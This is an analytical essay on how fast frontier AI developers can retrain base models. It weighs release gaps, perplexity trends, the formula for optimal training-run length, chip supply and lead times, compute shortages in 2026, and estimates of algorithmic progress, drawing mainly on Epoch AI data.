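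In August, OpenAI said it was slowing the development and release of new models because of security and alignment concerns, according to *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs* (Dupré, 2026). The gap between Astra's training and its launch is therefore a poor measure of how quickly the company could have moved.

A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, had replaced the first by November, but its name alone does not show whether it has a new base model. Infobae reported that OpenAI would train the next model on 400,000 chips, based on a narrower remark by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) quotes him as writing "400K GPUs coming online next". OpenAI could divide those GPUs among training, experiments and serving its users.

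Anthropic revealed Mythos, a large new model, in the spring of 2026, shortly before GPT-5.5 came out. The company has since postponed pretraining its next model until at least January 2027. Even if that run takes only three months, the new base model will not be ready before about April 2027, a year after Mythos. Unless Anthropic pretrained another base model in the meantime, the gap between its base models will be about three times as long as the gap between Spud and Astra.

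### Releases come faster than base models

OpenAI's releases between March and September 2026 show that release dates reveal little about retraining. The dates for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

| Release | Date in 2026 | Days since the release before it | Base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March | | undisclosed |
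| GPT-5.5 | 23 April | 49 | very probably Spud, a new one |
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July | 77 | undisclosed |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 56 | probably a new one |

A new named model appeared about every 60 days on average. The two that probably had new base models came out 133 days apart. That interval would be shorter if GPT-5.6 also had a new base model. If Astra turned out to be Spud with more training, the table would contain only one new base model in six months.

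Four months is fast by historical standards, because earlier generations were much larger jumps. Each GPT model up to GPT-4 was roughly a hundred times the size of the one before, according to Transformer. To make such a jump every two years, according to You, a developer would need to increase its computing capacity tenfold every year, which he considers unrealistic. A jump every three years would require about a fivefold annual increase, which he considers ambitious but feasible. He estimates that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025, so a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have used around half of them for three months, while the company also needed chips for its users and experiments.

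OpenAI planned to shut down its video app, Sora, partly to free up chips for its new model, Spud, according to a memo reported by The Decoder.

### Perplexity as a measure of base models

A new base model matters only if it is better than the old one, and product names are a poor guide to that. Perplexity is a more direct measure. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, which reports the perplexity of its base models since GPT-3.5.

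Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token in text it has not trained on. It is based on the log-perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss, which is the average negative natural logarithm of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. Lower is better. Suppose a model gives the correct tokens in a three-token text probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, so the log-perplexity is 0.77. Perplexity is *e* raised to that power, here about 2.2, which means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.2 equally likely tokens.

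OpenAI measures it on a fixed snapshot of the company's own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Pachocki's post gives approximate figures for several points, and Microsoft has tested its MAI-2 base model on the same code. The average probability in the last column below is the geometric mean, *e* to the power of minus the log-perplexity.

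| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Average probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.82 | 2.27 | 44% |
| OpenAI model that began solving open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50% to 51% |

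The steps look small but came with large changes in what the models could do. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4 could reason usefully in several written steps. Pachocki writes that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads the chart as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart, followed by steady gains from GPT-5.3 onwards. GPT-4.5, a larger model from February 2025, scored about as well as GPT-5.5 did more than a year later. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models. His conclusion counts against the first premise of the bottleneck argument, that a much better model needs a new training run from scratch.

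The flat stretch doesn't mean that OpenAI stopped pretraining. According to Epoch AI's estimate in Transformer, GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. A new base model that predicts no better than the old one may still be cheaper to train and run, but perplexity doesn't measure that gain. As Pachocki acknowledges, it also doesn't measure the gain from reasoning, because a model that works through a problem in writing performs far better even though its perplexity doesn't fall.

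Several technical problems make the curve less exact than it looks. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new method produces longer tokens, each one is harder to predict, so the change could hide some progress. OpenAI admits that the test set is small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but does not rule it out. Prediction error also can't fall to zero, because nobody can predict code perfectly, and OpenAI doesn't know how low it can go. Pachocki expects smaller drops in error to bring larger gains in ability as models approach that limit.

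The last model in the series, which OpenAI uses only internally, scores even better than GPT-6.2 Astra. So on this measure base models improved more in 2026 than in the nearly three years before it. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, sees this as confirmation that pretraining still improves models, but would like to see the same scores plotted against training FLOP instead of dates. Without that, outsiders can't tell how much of the gain came from larger runs and how much from better methods. Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute. He thinks automation played a smaller part, although AI has already made what he calls "meaningful design contributions" to the most recent models.

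## How long a developer should train before starting again

Between 2023 and early 2025, most frontier runs lasted about three months, even though the newest clusters could have repeated the older runs in days. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) works out how long a run can usefully last. A developer commits to particular chips and algorithms when a run starts. If both improve quickly, a rival that starts later with better ones can overtake that developer, so a run beyond some length produces a worse model than a shorter run that ends on the same day.

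### The best day to start

Suppose a developer has a fixed budget and a deadline, T. It spends the whole budget on chips on some day S and trains on them until T. If it buys later, it gets more computing power for its money but has less time to use it.

Sevilla and colleagues write H(S) for the computing speed that a dollar buys on day S, and assume that it grows exponentially at a rate g. By the deadline, each dollar has provided this much compute:

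F = H(S) × (T − S)

The rate g is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. If a dollar buys 1.35 times as much speed each year, g is ln 1.35, or 0.30.

Putting off the start by one day raises H(S) by a fraction g/365, no matter how long the developer has already waited. It also costs one day of training, which is a small part of a long run but a large part of a short one. Waiting therefore pays at first, and stops paying when the fraction gained equals the fraction lost. In terms of calculus, the derivative of F with respect to S is H(S) × [g(T − S) − 1], which is zero when

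T − S = 1/g

The best run length depends only on how fast the computing speed a dollar can buy improves, because the budget, the deadline and the initial price of chips all cancel out. In 2022 that speed was doubling about every two and a half years, which makes its annual growth rate, g, about 0.28 and the best run length, 1/g, 3.6 years.

Missing the best length by a moderate amount does little harm. A run that lasts x times the best length provides x × e^(1 − x) of the maximum compute:

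| Run length, as a multiple of the best length | Compute by the deadline, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25% |
| 0.25 | 53% |
| 0.5 | 82% |
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 74% |
| 3 | 41% |

Sevilla and colleagues argue that the best run length matters even though AI developers rarely have a fixed deadline and will often wait a few more weeks for a better model. They reason that because many developers start runs at different times, the one that releases the model with the most compute in any given quarter will be the one whose run came closest to the best length.

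*The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, a December 1999 paper by the astronomers Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, gets the same length without a deadline. It assumes a fixed amount of work and computing power that doubles every 18 months at a given price. A job that would take N months on today's computer finishes after s + N × 2^(−s/18) months if the researchers wait s months before buying a better one. The total is smallest if they wait until the calculation would take 18/ln 2 months, or about 26, which is again 1/g. A 41-month job finishes about three months sooner if they wait a year, while a job of less than 26 months finishes soonest if they start at once.

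For this reason, 1/g is better understood as an upper limit than as a target. A developer that can finish the model it wants in less than 1/g gains nothing by postponing the run.

### Better algorithms and growing budgets

While a developer waits, chips and algorithms improve and budgets grow. Sevilla and colleagues took the rate for algorithms from a study that found a 44-fold gain in the efficiency of image-recognition models over seven years. To estimate budget growth, they took the growth of training compute, which was doubling every 6.3 months, and subtracted the part due to better chips. If all these gains reward waiting in the same way, their rates can be added together.

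| What improves while the developer waits | Combined rate g | Best run length |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 0.28 | 3.6 years |
| Chips and algorithms | 0.82 | 1.2 years |
| Chips and budget | 1.31 | 9.1 months |
| Chips, algorithms and budget | 1.85 | 6.5 months |

An arithmetical error put the last figure at 2.5 months until June 2023, and some copies of the report still carry it.

A growing budget is a reason to wait only if the developer has to buy every chip before the run starts. If it can add chips during the run, it can spend new money as it arrives. Let I(S) be the budget on day S, growing at a rate g_I, and g_H the rate for chips. The compute of the run now has two parts, one from the chips bought at the start and one from those added later:

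F = H(S) × I(S) × (T − S) + ∫ H(u) × I′(u) × (T − u) du

The integral runs from S to T. If the developer starts a day later, its first purchase is larger, but only by the amount it would have spent that day anyway. The two effects of the budget cancel exactly, so the best length is again 1/g_H, or 3.6 years.

Until May 2026 the report had no result for a developer that adds chips during a run while algorithms also improve. Sebastian DeLorenzo then supplied one, and it shows that growing budgets matter after all. The developer can add chips halfway through but usually cannot change the algorithm. With L for the run length and g_S for the rate of software progress, the condition for the best length can be written as

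g_H × L + g_S × M = 1

where M is the run's total compute, expressed as the number of years the starting cluster alone would need to provide it. Without additional chips, M equals L and the formula reduces to 1/(g_H + g_S). With them, M is larger than L. The better algorithm that a developer gets by waiting then improves the output of all the later chips as well, while a day's delay loses only a day's work by the smaller starting cluster. With the 2022 growth rates, the best length falls from 1.2 years to 10.2 months.

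### The 2025 update

In 2025 Epoch AI repeated the calculation with newer growth rates. It put software progress at 3 times a year, and the growth in chip performance per dollar at 1.35 times:

1 / (ln 3 + ln 1.35) = 1 / (1.10 + 0.30) = 0.715 years, or 8.6 months

Because both rates are uncertain, the 90% interval for the limit on run length is 6.1 to 14.2 months. If run length keeps growing as it has since 2020, it would reach the limit in May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Epoch AI estimates that longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Once runs stop getting longer, developers will need to add chips faster to keep training compute growing at the same rate.

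The update leaves out rising budgets on the grounds that developers can add new chips partway through a run, but the 2026 correction weakens that argument. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that training costs grow by a factor of 3.5 each year, partly because runs are getting longer. If the chip budget grows by a factor of 2.5 to 3.5 each year, the corrected formula with the 2025 rates gives a limit of six to seven months instead of 8.6.

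Software progress affects the answer most and is also the least certain input. *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Anson Ho, Epoch AI, February 2026) estimates it at about 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. More recent Epoch AI data show that chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023. At these two rates, the limit on training time is 4.4 months, and Ho's interval gives a range of about 3 to 11 months. At the low end, today's three-month runs would already be as long as they should be.

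But a developer doesn't need to postpone a run to get some of that progress. Ho's estimate includes post-training, which a developer can keep improving after pretraining starts. He also suspects that much of the measured gain comes from a few algorithms that work better at larger scale, and a developer gets those gains by using more compute, not by starting later. Experiments led by Hans Gundlach, which Ho discusses, imply progress of only about 2.2 times a year for runs of around 10²³ FLOP. At that rate, the limit would be ten months.

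Chips also improve in jumps. The performance a dollar bought grew by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. If software progress is threefold a year, the first rate gives a limit of 10.4 months and the second gives 6.7. A developer that expects a new generation of chips soon therefore has more reason to wait than one that has just bought new chips. Sevilla and colleagues considered these generational jumps, but expected them to shift the best training length by only a few months.

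They had other reasons to think their figures were too high. A developer that can't predict the next improvement has reason to avoid tying up money in one long project. Long runs are also more likely to hit bugs that force the developer to throw away half-finished work.

### What faster progress would do to run length

The best training length is 1/g, so it shrinks as progress accelerates. The table below shows how it changes if software progress speeds up while chips keep improving at the 2025 rate. These figures follow from the formula and are not findings or predictions by Epoch AI.

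| Speed of software progress, compared with the 2025 estimate | Time for a threefold gain in efficiency | Best run length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 times | 12 months | 8.6 months |
| 2 times | 6 months | 4.8 months |
| 5 times | 73 days | 63 days |
| 10 times | 37 days | 32 days |
| 20 times | 18 days | 16 days |

At ten times today's pace of progress, a developer that began an 8.6-month run would be using badly outdated algorithms by the end. A rival could wait more than seven months, train for one, and release a much better model on the same day. So the second premise of the bottleneck argument, that a run takes months, partly reflects a choice developers make at today's pace. In Forethought's 2025 note on retraining, runs also get shorter as software progress accelerates.

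A shorter run on the same cluster uses fewer FLOP, so it needs better algorithms to produce an equally capable model. A developer whose last run took 90 days would need algorithms 2.8 times as efficient before a 32-day run could match it. If algorithms improved at ten times the current speed, that gain would take about 34 days, after which the developer could switch to 32-day runs without releasing a weaker model.

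The formula covers only the training run, and the other stages of retraining might not shrink with it. If every model needs a month of post-training and testing, as GPT-5.5 apparently did, the best run length is still 1/g, because the extra month is the same whenever the run starts. But the model is more out of date at release. At today's pace, algorithms improve by about 10% during that month. At ten times the pace, they improve 2.5-fold, and that month is almost as long as the run. A developer would then have a strong incentive to cut testing.

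The table also takes the speed of software progress as given, so it cannot show whether slow retraining would prevent progress from reaching that speed.

### How developers actually choose

The formula describes a developer that wants as much compute as possible for its money. *Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”* (2023), a LessWrong post from a mentoring programme between Epoch AI and students in Harvard's AI Safety Team, used past training runs to test whether real developers behave this way. It started with 746 runs, but most had no recorded length, and only 95 remained for most of the analysis.

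The post first compared those runs with the upper limits, which it had recalculated with a newer estimate of software progress. The longest run, from 2019, lasted six months.

| What improves while the developer waits | Limit in the 2023 post | Consistent with a six-month run? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 42.6 months | yes |
| Chips and algorithms | 10.0 months | yes |
| Chips and budget | 9.1 months | yes |
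| Chips, algorithms and budget | 5.4 months | no |

Epoch AI's current list includes a longer run, the 296 days that OpenAI spent training its Dota 2 program in 2018 and 2019. At 9.7 months, it also exceeds the third limit. But it is a poor test of the formula, because OpenAI kept changing the program's design and settings during the run and so was not committed to its original algorithms. Those changes increased the amount of training needed. A commenter on a forum copy of *The longest training run* pointed out that when OpenAI later trained the final design from scratch, it needed only 20% as much training.

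The post then examined whether developers face the trade-off the formula assumes. If they did, those who trained for longer in a given year should have used worse chips, since they had to buy them earlier. The data showed no such relationship in any year except 2016, which had only four runs. On average, developers used chips that were 2.5 years old, which gave them about half the compute that the best available chips would have provided for the same money. Runs of more than 100 hours used chips of the same average age, and runs of more than 10²⁰ FLOP used chips that were three years old on average.

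One reason is that a new generation of chips arrives only every one to two years, so a developer planning a three-month run usually can't get better chips by starting a few weeks later. Another is that developers keep using a chip design for frontier training for a median of 2.7 years, according to Epoch AI.

The post also includes statements from people in the chat community of EleutherAI, a group that trains openly available models. They said that researchers don't plan runs around future chips and algorithms because both are too hard to predict. They also claimed that OpenAI lengthened GPT-4's training by changing hardware partway through. This is hearsay, but if true, even the leading developer had not planned for the better chips.

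The post expresses more than 95% confidence that the formula does not describe how developers have chosen run lengths, and 85% confidence that it won't in future. It still considers most of the upper limits plausible. As a cruder alternative, it suggests a soft limit of about six months for runs before 2030, based on the longest run in the data and a noisy upward trend in each year's longest run.

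Most of this evidence comes from small models. Even the group of larger runs started at 10²⁰ FLOP, about 3,000 times less than GPT-3 used in 2020. A university group that trains for a few days on whatever chips it has gains little from careful timing, while a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a run has much more reason to plan when to start. The test is good evidence against the formula as a general description of AI research, but weaker evidence about frontier developers. It also does little to weaken the upper limit, because a developer that has goals other than compute per dollar, such as releasing early, would train for less time than the formula recommends.

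Epoch AI largely accepted this in a comment on the post, saying that developers mostly weigh how much the model is still improving against the attention and market share they lose by releasing it later. It still expected a limit of about a year to hold roughly, as long as chips and algorithms kept improving at recent rates. Besiroglu had earlier defended the formula more directly, writing under the forum copy of the 2022 report that typical runs were not far from the lengths the formula recommended. Those recommendations ranged from 2.5 months to 3.6 years at the time, so the match is weak evidence for the formula.

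The decision the comment describes also leads to shorter runs when progress is fast, even if developers don't know the formula. If rivals release better models every few weeks, a developer loses more attention and market share for each extra week it trains, and its model goes out of date sooner.

### Renting chips

The formula also depends on the developer buying its chips. Every day that chips it owns stand unused is a loss, which is the main reason to train for a long time. A developer that rents by the hour has no such reason, because a chip-hour does the same work whenever it is used. If rents fall, waiting makes each chip-hour cheaper, so the cheapest plan would be to wait until just before the deadline and rent an enormous cluster for a few days. Sevilla and colleagues accept this and say that their formula does not apply when a developer rents only a small fraction of the available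 capacity.

OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies with the best-known frontier models, mostly rent computing power from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026). But they do not rent by the hour. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), OpenAI reportedly relies mostly on long-term contracts, which keep the same chips available to it for several years. SemiAnalysis reports that AI companies dominate the market for four- to five-year contracts, which often cover tens of thousands of chips at a time.

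Short rentals at frontier scale were hardly possible in 2026. SemiAnalysis found that on-demand capacity had sold out for every type of chip, and that half the providers it asked did not have even 64 H100s or H200s to rent. An 11-day run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would also need about a tenth of the world's stock of AI computing power in January 2026. One-year H100 rents rose between October 2025 and March 2026, so a developer that waited those five months got 28% less compute for its money.

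A long contract therefore works much like ownership, except that the developer can't count on getting better or cheaper chips by waiting. If it has to use the same cluster whenever it starts, it gains from waiting only through software progress. If that progress triples effective compute each year, the limit on run length is 1/ln 3 years, or 10.9 months. A three-month run would reach 57% of the effective compute of a 10.9-month run that ended on the same day, but it would leave the cluster free for nearly eight more months for experiments, post-training or paying customers.

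## How fast training compute can grow

A developer can shorten its training runs by improving its methods or by getting more chips. The third premise of the bottleneck argument is that neither chip supply nor training efficiency can grow fast enough to cut a run to weeks. Both have grown several-fold over a year, which is enough to retrain last year's model in weeks. Within a month, though, a developer that wants a much larger run can do little except reassign chips it already has.

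### Where the growth has come from

Epoch AI publishes current estimates of the main trends, and its separate data on chip production cover the total stock of AI chips.

| What is growing | Growth per year | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models, since 2020 | 5 times | 17 months |
| Cost of a frontier training run | 3.5 times | 22 months |
| Total computing power of the world's AI chips, since 2022 | 3.3 times | 23 months |
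| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5 times | 30 months |
| Chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49 times | 5.8 years |

Training cost has grown 3.5x a year while compute has grown 5x, because a dollar buys more compute each year. These rates imply that compute per dollar grows about 1.4x a year, close to the measured improvement in chips. If the cost trend continued, a run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $43 billion in three years. OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion on all its computing in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

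Training compute has also grown faster than the world's stock of chips, so the largest runs have used a rising share of those chips. That share is still small. GPT-6 Astra's chips, equal to about 250,000 H100s, were a little over 1% of the 20 million H100-equivalents that chip makers had sold by the end of 2025.

Epoch AI fitted separate trends to the chips and run lengths of the largest models since 2018 to find out where the growth in training compute came from.

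| Source of growth | Growth per year (median) | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of total growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69 times | 1.50 to 1.91 | about 40% |
| Faster chips | 1.41 times | 1.36 to 1.48 | about 27% |
| Longer runs | 1.53 times | 1.37 to 1.71 | about 33% |

The three medians multiply to 3.6, somewhat less than the 4.2 that Epoch AI measured directly, because many models lack a figure for at least one of them. Among the five largest models at any time, the number of chips accounted for a larger share of the growth, nearly half. Utilisation may have improved by a factor of about 1.1 a year, but Epoch AI left it out because only 22 models had usable figures.

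### What happens when runs stop getting longer

If training runs stopped getting 1.4 times longer each year, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold. After three years, the largest run would use 46 times today's compute instead of 125 times.

To make up for it, developers would have to increase the number of chips in the largest run 3.5-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold, assuming chips keep getting 1.41 times faster each year. Epoch AI suggests they could do this by building clusters more quickly or spreading one run over several clusters.

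Grok 3 came out 23 months after GPT-4 and used 17 times the compute, so training compute grew about 4.3-fold a year without longer training runs. xAI did this by building its Colossus data centre in 122 days.

The computing power of the leading AI cluster has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2019, according to Epoch AI. Once training runs fill the largest cluster and stop getting longer, their compute can grow only as fast as the cluster does, unless developers connect several sites or use their chips more efficiently. At 2.5-fold a year, a tenfold increase in training compute takes about two and a half years.

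### How long it takes to get more chips

The time it takes to get more computing power depends on how much a developer wants. Epoch AI estimates the lead time, from planning a project to using the result, at each level of investment:

| Investment in compute | Main step | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | about 6 months |
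| $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Building a very large data centre and its power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Building an advanced chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

A customer of Google's cloud service could reserve up to 1,024 chips between six hours and three days ahead. That is enough for a run of about 10²⁴ FLOP, a thousandth of the compute reported for Astra. For larger runs, developers have to buy chips or sign long contracts. Meta needed six months to add 10,000 chips to one of its clusters. The equipment for upgrading a chip factory takes 12 to 18 months to arrive. It then has to be installed, and reducing defects is slow.

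By Epoch AI's rule of thumb, each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. Investors also prefer to expand in steps and check the returns after each one, so longer lead times slow the whole sequence. Epoch AI expected these delays to push a developer's trillion-dollar cluster from around 2030, on the old trend, to around 2035.

The slowdown had not clearly arrived by late 2026. The forecast assumed that OpenAI's compute, measured by spending, was growing about 2.2-fold a year, but the $50 billion the company committed for 2026 is roughly triple its 2025 budget. Meta's Hyperion data centre also seems to be ahead of the forecast, which put it in late 2029 or 2030. Epoch AI now estimates that it will have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, though the two dates may refer to different stages of construction. Epoch AI applied its argument mainly to a developer's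 total stock of chips, and thought that training runs could keep growing fivefold for another year or two by taking a larger share of that stock.

Among the sites in Epoch AI's database of large data centres, the time from the start of construction to one gigawatt of power ranges from 1 to 3.6 years. Epoch AI counts from when it can see workers clearing land or finds a building permit, so these figures leave out most of the earlier search for land and power. It also assumes that a building starts operating about 150 days after it gets its roof, since workers still have to install the racks, cooling and network.

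Money speeds up the growth of training compute less than one might expect. In November 2025, when Anthropic had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue, it announced a $50 billion investment in American data centres. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the project, including $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of TPUs, Google's AI chips. Lenders committed the TPU money at once but will release it in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, as the equipment arrives. Different developers are building the data centres at five sites, because few sites have a large power connection, permits and equipment. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. This case is limited evidence for the whole industry, because it involves only one company, and Google and the chip company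 Broadcom had agreed to cover part of any losses the lenders made.

A training run ten times larger than Astra's reported 10²⁷ FLOP would need about 3.7 million H100-equivalents to finish in 90 days at 35% utilisation. No known site is that large. Colossus 2, with 1.5 million, would take 220 days if it were used for nothing else. The planned Hyperion site would be just large enough, but on the current schedule it is more than a year away. A developer that decided on such a run in December 2026 could not start it within weeks, however much it spent.

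### The shortages of 2026

Even ordinary expansion was difficult in 2026. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips*, published in May by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued that chip production had become a limit on the build-out. An AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory, which feeds it data quickly, and advanced packaging, which joins the memory to the processor. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used more than 90% of the world's supply of both in 2025, according to Epoch AI. AI chips already take almost all of the supply, so the industry can't get much more by outbidding other buyers, and suppliers have to build new capacity.

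In April, The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute* reported that renting an Nvidia Blackwell chip for an hour cost $4.08, up from $2.75 two months earlier. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that the largest cloud companies were investing nearly $700 billion that year and still couldn't get enough computing power to meet demand.

Reports differ on what was scarcest. Ivan Chiam of SemiAnalysis said in Hindustan Times' *The AI rush is hitting a bottleneck* that there were too few chips to fill the data centres under construction. Tangermann, in *OpenAI’s Latest Thing It’s Bragging About Is Actually Kind of Sad*, cited reporting that about half the data centres due to open in the United States faced delay or cancellation, partly because of a shortage of electrical components. Both can be true, since training needs chips and power. Local opposition also blocked or delayed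 American projects worth $156 billion in 2025, by one count that Hindustan Times cites.

Even so, the supply of AI chips was growing quickly. NVIDIA reported that its data centre revenue in the quarter to late October 2026 was 110% higher than a year before. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled in a single quarter, to 2 million H100-equivalents, which is more than OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. Demand grew faster still, and Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, last updated on 18 November, says it continues to exceed supply.

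Buyers have responded by ordering far ahead. Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers rose from $119 billion to $390 billion in two quarters, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. It expects to fulfil only $69 billion of that by late January 2027 and more than half in the fiscal year after. Installation is comparatively quick, since the largest cloud companies had Nvidia's new Vera Rubin systems working in about a month. A developer that ordered a year ago can therefore add a great deal of computing power in one quarter, while one that decides today mostly has to wait.

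### How much of the world's computing power developers can take

Frontier developers can also increase their computing power by taking a larger share of the available chips. Epoch AI's estimates of the computing power five of them used in December 2025 have wide margins of error, especially for Google and Meta, which divide their chips between AI research and other businesses.

| Developer | H100-equivalents (median) | 90% interval |
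|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 |

The estimate for OpenAI is the best supported, because the company has disclosed the electrical capacity of its data centres, which was about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Its computing power grew faster than its electrical capacity, roughly quadrupling each year, because newer chips do more computation per watt.

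Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers together used less than half of the world's AI computing power, and that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20%. Those two can therefore increase their computing power faster than the world's total grows for a while. If they started with 20% and quadrupled their computing power each year while the world's total tripled, they would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five.

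Training compute can keep growing several-fold a year for some years, but only while the leading developers have other people's chips left to rent. After that, its growth would have to slow to that of the chip industry. For training compute to keep quadrupling every year even then, the industry would have to more than double its annual investment each year, from a level that Epoch AI expects to approach $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. Epoch AI considers this possible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

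AI developers can sometimes rent a lot of compute at once. In spring 2026, Anthropic agreed to take over all of xAI's Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, a quarter the size of Anthropic's fleet in December 2025. A deal like this avoids the wait for construction, but it depends on a rival having spare chips.

### Moving chips from other work

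A developer can enlarge a training run fastest by taking chips from its other work. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took only 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. Their higher figure for MiniMax, 22.6%, is less certain because it depends heavily on the company's video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. Leaving out the Hailuo models lowers MiniMax's share to about 12%, but that is too low because the total still includes the research spending on Hailuo.

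Final training runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's research compute spending, averaged over a year. If OpenAI had spent all that money on a single 90-day run, the run would have used about 39% of its research compute while it lasted. Giving it the other research chips would then have made it only 2.6 times as large, rather than ten times.

Astra's run suggests a similar amount of slack. It used chips equal to a seventh of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. The company split its computing power in 2025 about evenly between research and serving users. If that split held during Astra's training, all the research chips could have supported a run about 3.5 times as large, and the entire fleet one about seven times as large. The real limits were probably somewhat higher, because OpenAI's fleet kept growing in 2026 and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than a final run does. But the chips are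 of several types and spread across many sites, which makes it hard to use them all for one run.

A developer could use the same slack to shorten a run. At 35% utilisation, OpenAI's entire December 2025 fleet could have performed 10²⁷ FLOP in 19 days. But a developer could do this only once, because after it has moved all its chips to training, the next increase has to come from new chips.

Moving chips from experiments to a training run would also slow research, because researchers would find fewer ways to make the next run more efficient. Moving chips from users would reduce revenue and might drive users away. The Decoder reported that Anthropic's programming interface was available only 98.95% of the time in the 90 days to 8 April, against an industry norm of 99.99%, and that some business customers had moved to other providers. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates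 that the world's capacity to serve AI models grows about 3.4-fold a year, while demand grows about tenfold. If that continues, developers will lose more for each chip they take from users.

### How fast training is becoming more efficient

Better methods can shorten a training run without new chips, but nobody knows precisely how fast they are improving. Epoch AI's estimate of threefold a year is close to two others cited in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 post: a guess by Amodei of about fourfold, and an estimate of about threefold from *The Price of Progress* (2025). That paper started from the falling price of getting a given test result from openly available models and removed the part of the decline due to cheaper hardware, so its estimate describes the efficiency of running models, and only indirectly that of training them.

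Other estimates are much higher. The forecaster Eli Lifland reviewed the available figures and settled on about 6.3-fold, still below Ho's tenfold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimated how fast the smallest amount of training compute used to reach each level of capability has fallen. It put the fall at a factor of about 60 a year, which halves the compute needed every two months. This figure averages the trends at different levels of capability, weighted by the author's own judgement.

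Matching an existing model is easier than building a better one, because the developer knows that the result is possible and can often train on the outputs of a stronger model, a technique called distillation. In an early example that Ho cites, DistilBERT kept 97% of the abilities of the language model BERT with 3% of its training compute. A developer that wants to reproduce its own model from last year already has the stronger model, so it might gain far more than threefold. A developer that wants a model better than any existing one can't rely on such gains.

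These estimates rest on little data. Measuring software progress requires the training compute, release date and capability of many models, but companies keep training compute secret and capability tests soon become too easy. Estimates in the studies Ho collected range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. One common method assumes that all developers have equally good software at the same time. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that they don't, and that true progress could be up to nine times slower than Ho's own earlier estimate.

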